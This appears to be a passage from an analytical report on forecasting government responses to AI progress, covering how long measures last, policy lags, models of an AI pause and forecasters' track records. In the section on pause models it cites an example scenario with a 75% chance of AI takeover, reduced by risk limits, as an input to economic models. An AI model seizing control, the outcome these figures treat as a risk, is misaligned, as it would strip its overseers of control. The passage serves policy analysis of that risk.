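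A forecaster who treats every event as independent would put far too low a probability on a quiet period. At the lower end of the original interval, 0.70 events a month, the chance of six months without an event is exp(−6 × 0.70), or 1.5%. The chance of six months without a new cluster is between 8% and 57%.

### How quickly a response decays

Biden's order lasted 448 days. Under the same exponential assumption, this one case is consistent with an average lifetime for such orders of anywhere from 121 days to 48 years.

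The order is even less informative because of when it ended. Trump revoked it on Inauguration Day and would presumably have done so whenever Biden had signed it. If Biden had signed it six months earlier, it would have lasted about 630 days, even if political support had faded at the same rate. The 448 days from signing to inauguration are therefore almost no evidence about the half-life of political support.

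Leaving out measures that are still in force also makes decay look too fast. The next table adds three laws: China's interim measures, the EU's duties on general-purpose models and SB 53. The half-life is the total time in force divided by the number of measures that ended, multiplied by ln 2.

| Measures included | Endings | Total days in force by 5 December 2026 | Estimated half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
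| Biden's order | 1 | 448 | 10 months |
| The order and the three laws | 1 | 2,484 | 4.7 years |
| The same, plus the June 2026 export-control directive | 2 | 2,502 | 2.4 years |
| The same, plus Anthropic's original promise to pause | 3 | 3,391 | 2.1 years |

Adding the directive, which was in force for only 18 days, halves the half-life. An average of the two measures also would not describe how either one ended, because they ended for different reasons. Trump revoked the order because he opposed it, whereas the Commerce Department lifted the directive once Anthropic had a new filter.

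### Advocacy, learning and untested capabilities

More data of the same kind would narrow these intervals, but it would not separate the effect of better AI from the effect of people campaigning about it, because better AI affects policy partly by prompting people to campaign. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) were reacting partly to their companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave the speed of recent progress as one of two reasons for a slowdown.

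Suppose a ten-point gain in capability strengthens the response by 1 unit directly and by another 2 through advocacy. A model that leaves out advocacy would estimate the effect of capability at 3 units. Its forecasts would be good while capability and advocacy rise together, but if advocates lost their funding or credibility, its estimate would be three times the actual effect.

Governments also learn from earlier episodes, so the average of the two lags, 334 and 56 days, describes neither the inexperienced government of 2023 nor the better prepared one of 2026. Extending the trend is also unreliable, since another sixfold fall would give a lag of only nine days.

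Officials might also learn to discount warnings. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economics paper that models how to regulate a risky technology, calls the 2023 pause letter premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. An official who agreed would react less to the next letter, even if its evidence were stronger. Officials' learning could therefore bias a forecast in either direction.

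Forecasters most need the response function for AI systems unlike any in the record, which is the hardest problem in fitting one. Between late 2022 and June 2026, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from about 119 to 162. Let $x$ be the number of points above 120, and compare two possible responses, $x$ and $x^2/40$. Both equal 0 at a score of 120 and 40 at a score of 160, but at 200 the first equals 80 and the second 160. They also differ between 120 and 160, but measures of response strength are too crude to show which is right. The period also contains no AI disaster with mass casualties, so there is no direct evidence of how governments would react to one.

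### What the data can still do

Four years of evidence are enough to rule out several extreme assumptions. Governments can act before a catastrophe, as presidents of both parties did. Rules can loosen as well as tighten, and a government hostile to regulation can change its position. The directive against Anthropic shows that officials do not always need years to stop a release.

The record also gives rough ranges for lags, from 56 days for the faster American order to 34 months for SB 53. These are sensible starting values for a simulation if it also allows for much shorter and longer lags.

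Federal policy reversed direction twice in about four years. At that rate, the chance of at least one more reversal within two years is

$$1 - e^{-2 \times 2/4} \approx 63\%$$

The 63% estimate is weak because the 95% interval for the underlying rate implies a chance anywhere from 11% to 97%. It is still enough to reject a forecast that the policy of December 2026 will continue unchanged.

A forecaster can also use the record to weight competing models instead of choosing one. Suppose the capability model gave a 10% chance to the retreat of 2025 and a 60% chance to the surge of 2026, the surge model gave 60% and 10%, and the attention model gave 50% and 30%. If all three start with equal weight, their new weights are proportional to 0.06, 0.06 and 0.15, which makes them 22%, 22% and 56%. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why a model that fits many outcomes, like the attention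 model, gains only a modest lead when its probability is spread among them.

Longer-range scenarios are harder to weight. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, 2025) describes four: light regulation, an American national project, an international halt, and mutual threats of sabotage. (Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 essay.) Barnett and Scher rated the danger of each but gave no probabilities. They did expect light regulation to be unstable, because governments would intervene as AI became strategically important. The events of 2026 are a reason to take that prediction seriously. Those events are much weaker evidence about an international halt, because no government has tried one.

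### Policy parameters in models of a pause

Economists and forecasters have recently modelled what a pause or slowdown would achieve. Several of them rely on AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026. It gives an example in which AI goes from fully automating coding to beating top experts at virtually every cognitive task in 18 months, with a 75% chance of an AI takeover. A regime of risk limits cuts that to about 40%, or roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. The arithmetic works if the risk is spread over 18 months:

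$$\frac{-\ln(1 - 0.40)}{3 \times 18} \approx 0.95\%$$

The project offered these figures "for the sake of example". Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, then used them in three 2026 papers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether a regulator can limit both danger and delay. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause agreed by two rival countries, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models competition between laboratories.

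*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect of the waiting period that Amodei proposed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to analyze when two states would both stop developing superintelligence.

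| Model | Assumed policy | Source of the main numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan, on ceilings | A monthly limit on risk, and at most 12 months' delay | AI Futures Project's example | 8% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, if safety research is just productive enough |
| Gan, on agreements | Two countries pause and monitor each other | The same example, plus assumed payoffs | The agreement can last 18.9 months |
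| Gan, on laboratories | One limit on research binds every company | The same example, plus an assumed prize for winning | Development takes 69 months instead of 18 |
| Larsen and Dean | A 15% limit on capabilities research from January 2027 | Their own proposal | About a year's delay |
| Lifland | A wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 | Amodei's proposal | AI automates nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later |
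| Roussel and colleagues | Each state either races or pauses | A 15% risk from racing, based on expert surveys | A joint pause can serve both states' interests |

None of these models estimates a policy parameter from what governments have done. Gan says that the numbers describe a scenario. Such models are a reasonable way to study whether a policy would work if someone adopted it, but a forecaster who quotes their results as predictions assumes that someone will adopt it.

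The record suggests that some of the assumptions are optimistic. In Gan's work on ceilings, the most advanced model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety, or about 17 months in total. The regulator has to keep the rule in place throughout, and development may take up to 30 months. Biden's order, which required far less of companies, lasted less than 15 months.

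The start dates would also be hard to meet. Larsen and Dean published their proposal on 18 November 2026, 44 days before the limit would begin. Even Trump's order, which bound no developer, took longer than 44 days. Lifland acknowledges that a January 2027 start is a generous assumption.

Roussel and colleagues come closest to using observed behaviour. They cite the pause letter, Biden's order, the Bletchley summit and the safety institutes as evidence that states increasingly fear losing control of AI. In their model, a state in an even race will pause alongside its rival if

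$$C \geq \frac{W}{2(1-s)}\left(1 - e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right) - 1$$

Here $C$ is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely, $W$ is the advantage of winning over losing, $1-s$ is the 15% risk from racing, and $\sigma$ is uncertainty about the technology. With $\sigma$ at 0.1 and $W$ at 1, a catastrophe has to be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If $W$ is 0.7, the threshold falls to 0.8.

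Their evidence for a rising $C$ omits the revocation of Biden's order. A decline in concern could explain the revocation, but so could a rise in $W$ as officials came to see AI as a race with China. We cannot tell from the policy record alone which changed, so it only weakly supports the claim that perceived danger drives what states do.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes nearly the opposite assumption about fear. In its model of a race, a limited disaster raises the expected loss from catastrophe equally for the leader and the follower, so the two increases cancel out and neither slows down. A disaster would slow the race only if it led governments to change the incentives, for instance by making developers liable for harm. Events after the July 2026 hack fit this so far, since no leading developer announced a delay for four months and Congress passed no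 liability law. But the hack was a small incident, and five months may be too short a test.

Even direct estimates of whether governments will adopt a policy can change quickly. By the time Lawfare recorded a podcast about the AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown, Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, had already revised an estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. A policy may also not work as modelled once governments adopt it. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a poorly implemented pause could do harm.

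### How well forecasters have predicted AI policy

Scored forecasts would be a useful check on all of these models, but there appears to be no large set devoted to AI policy. The longest public record is that of the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field that makes predictions for the following year. Of its 69 graded predictions since 2018, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partly right predictions.

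These figures cover every subject, including products and investment. The report also grades its own predictions, though it publishes the reasons for its grades. The predictions carry no probabilities, so nobody can check whether events considered 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

One of their policy predictions, made in 2025, was that Trump would issue an executive order against state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. The order came within two months, but the ruling did not, so they graded the prediction as partly right. They had reasoned that demand for preemption remained after the Senate's 99–1 vote and that the administration would turn to executive action. In this case, reasoning from what the administration wanted worked better than extrapolating from the vote would have.

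A workshop that Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute ran in 2023 is a weaker test. Only five or six people answered the average question, and the organizers warned against treating the results as authoritative. In one of the workshop's illustrative stories, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025, and a campaign of AI-assisted blackmail in 2026 leads to a treaty limiting training runs. The date for GPT-5 was almost exactly right, but the treaty did not happen. The story also placed China at least five years behind, while DeepSeek was about eight months behind in American tests in 2026. Because the story was a scenario rather than a forecast, it shouldn't count as a miss, but it was more accurate about the next model than about the politics.

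The Forecasting Research Institute has started a three-year panel of experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public, which should eventually produce better evidence. Its separate survey on major AI risks already shows how hard scoring will be. If the June 2026 directive counts as restricting a release, the experts' median forecast of a 25% chance by 2028 has a squared error of (1 − 0.25)², or 0.56, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The institute does not count the directive, so the question is still open.
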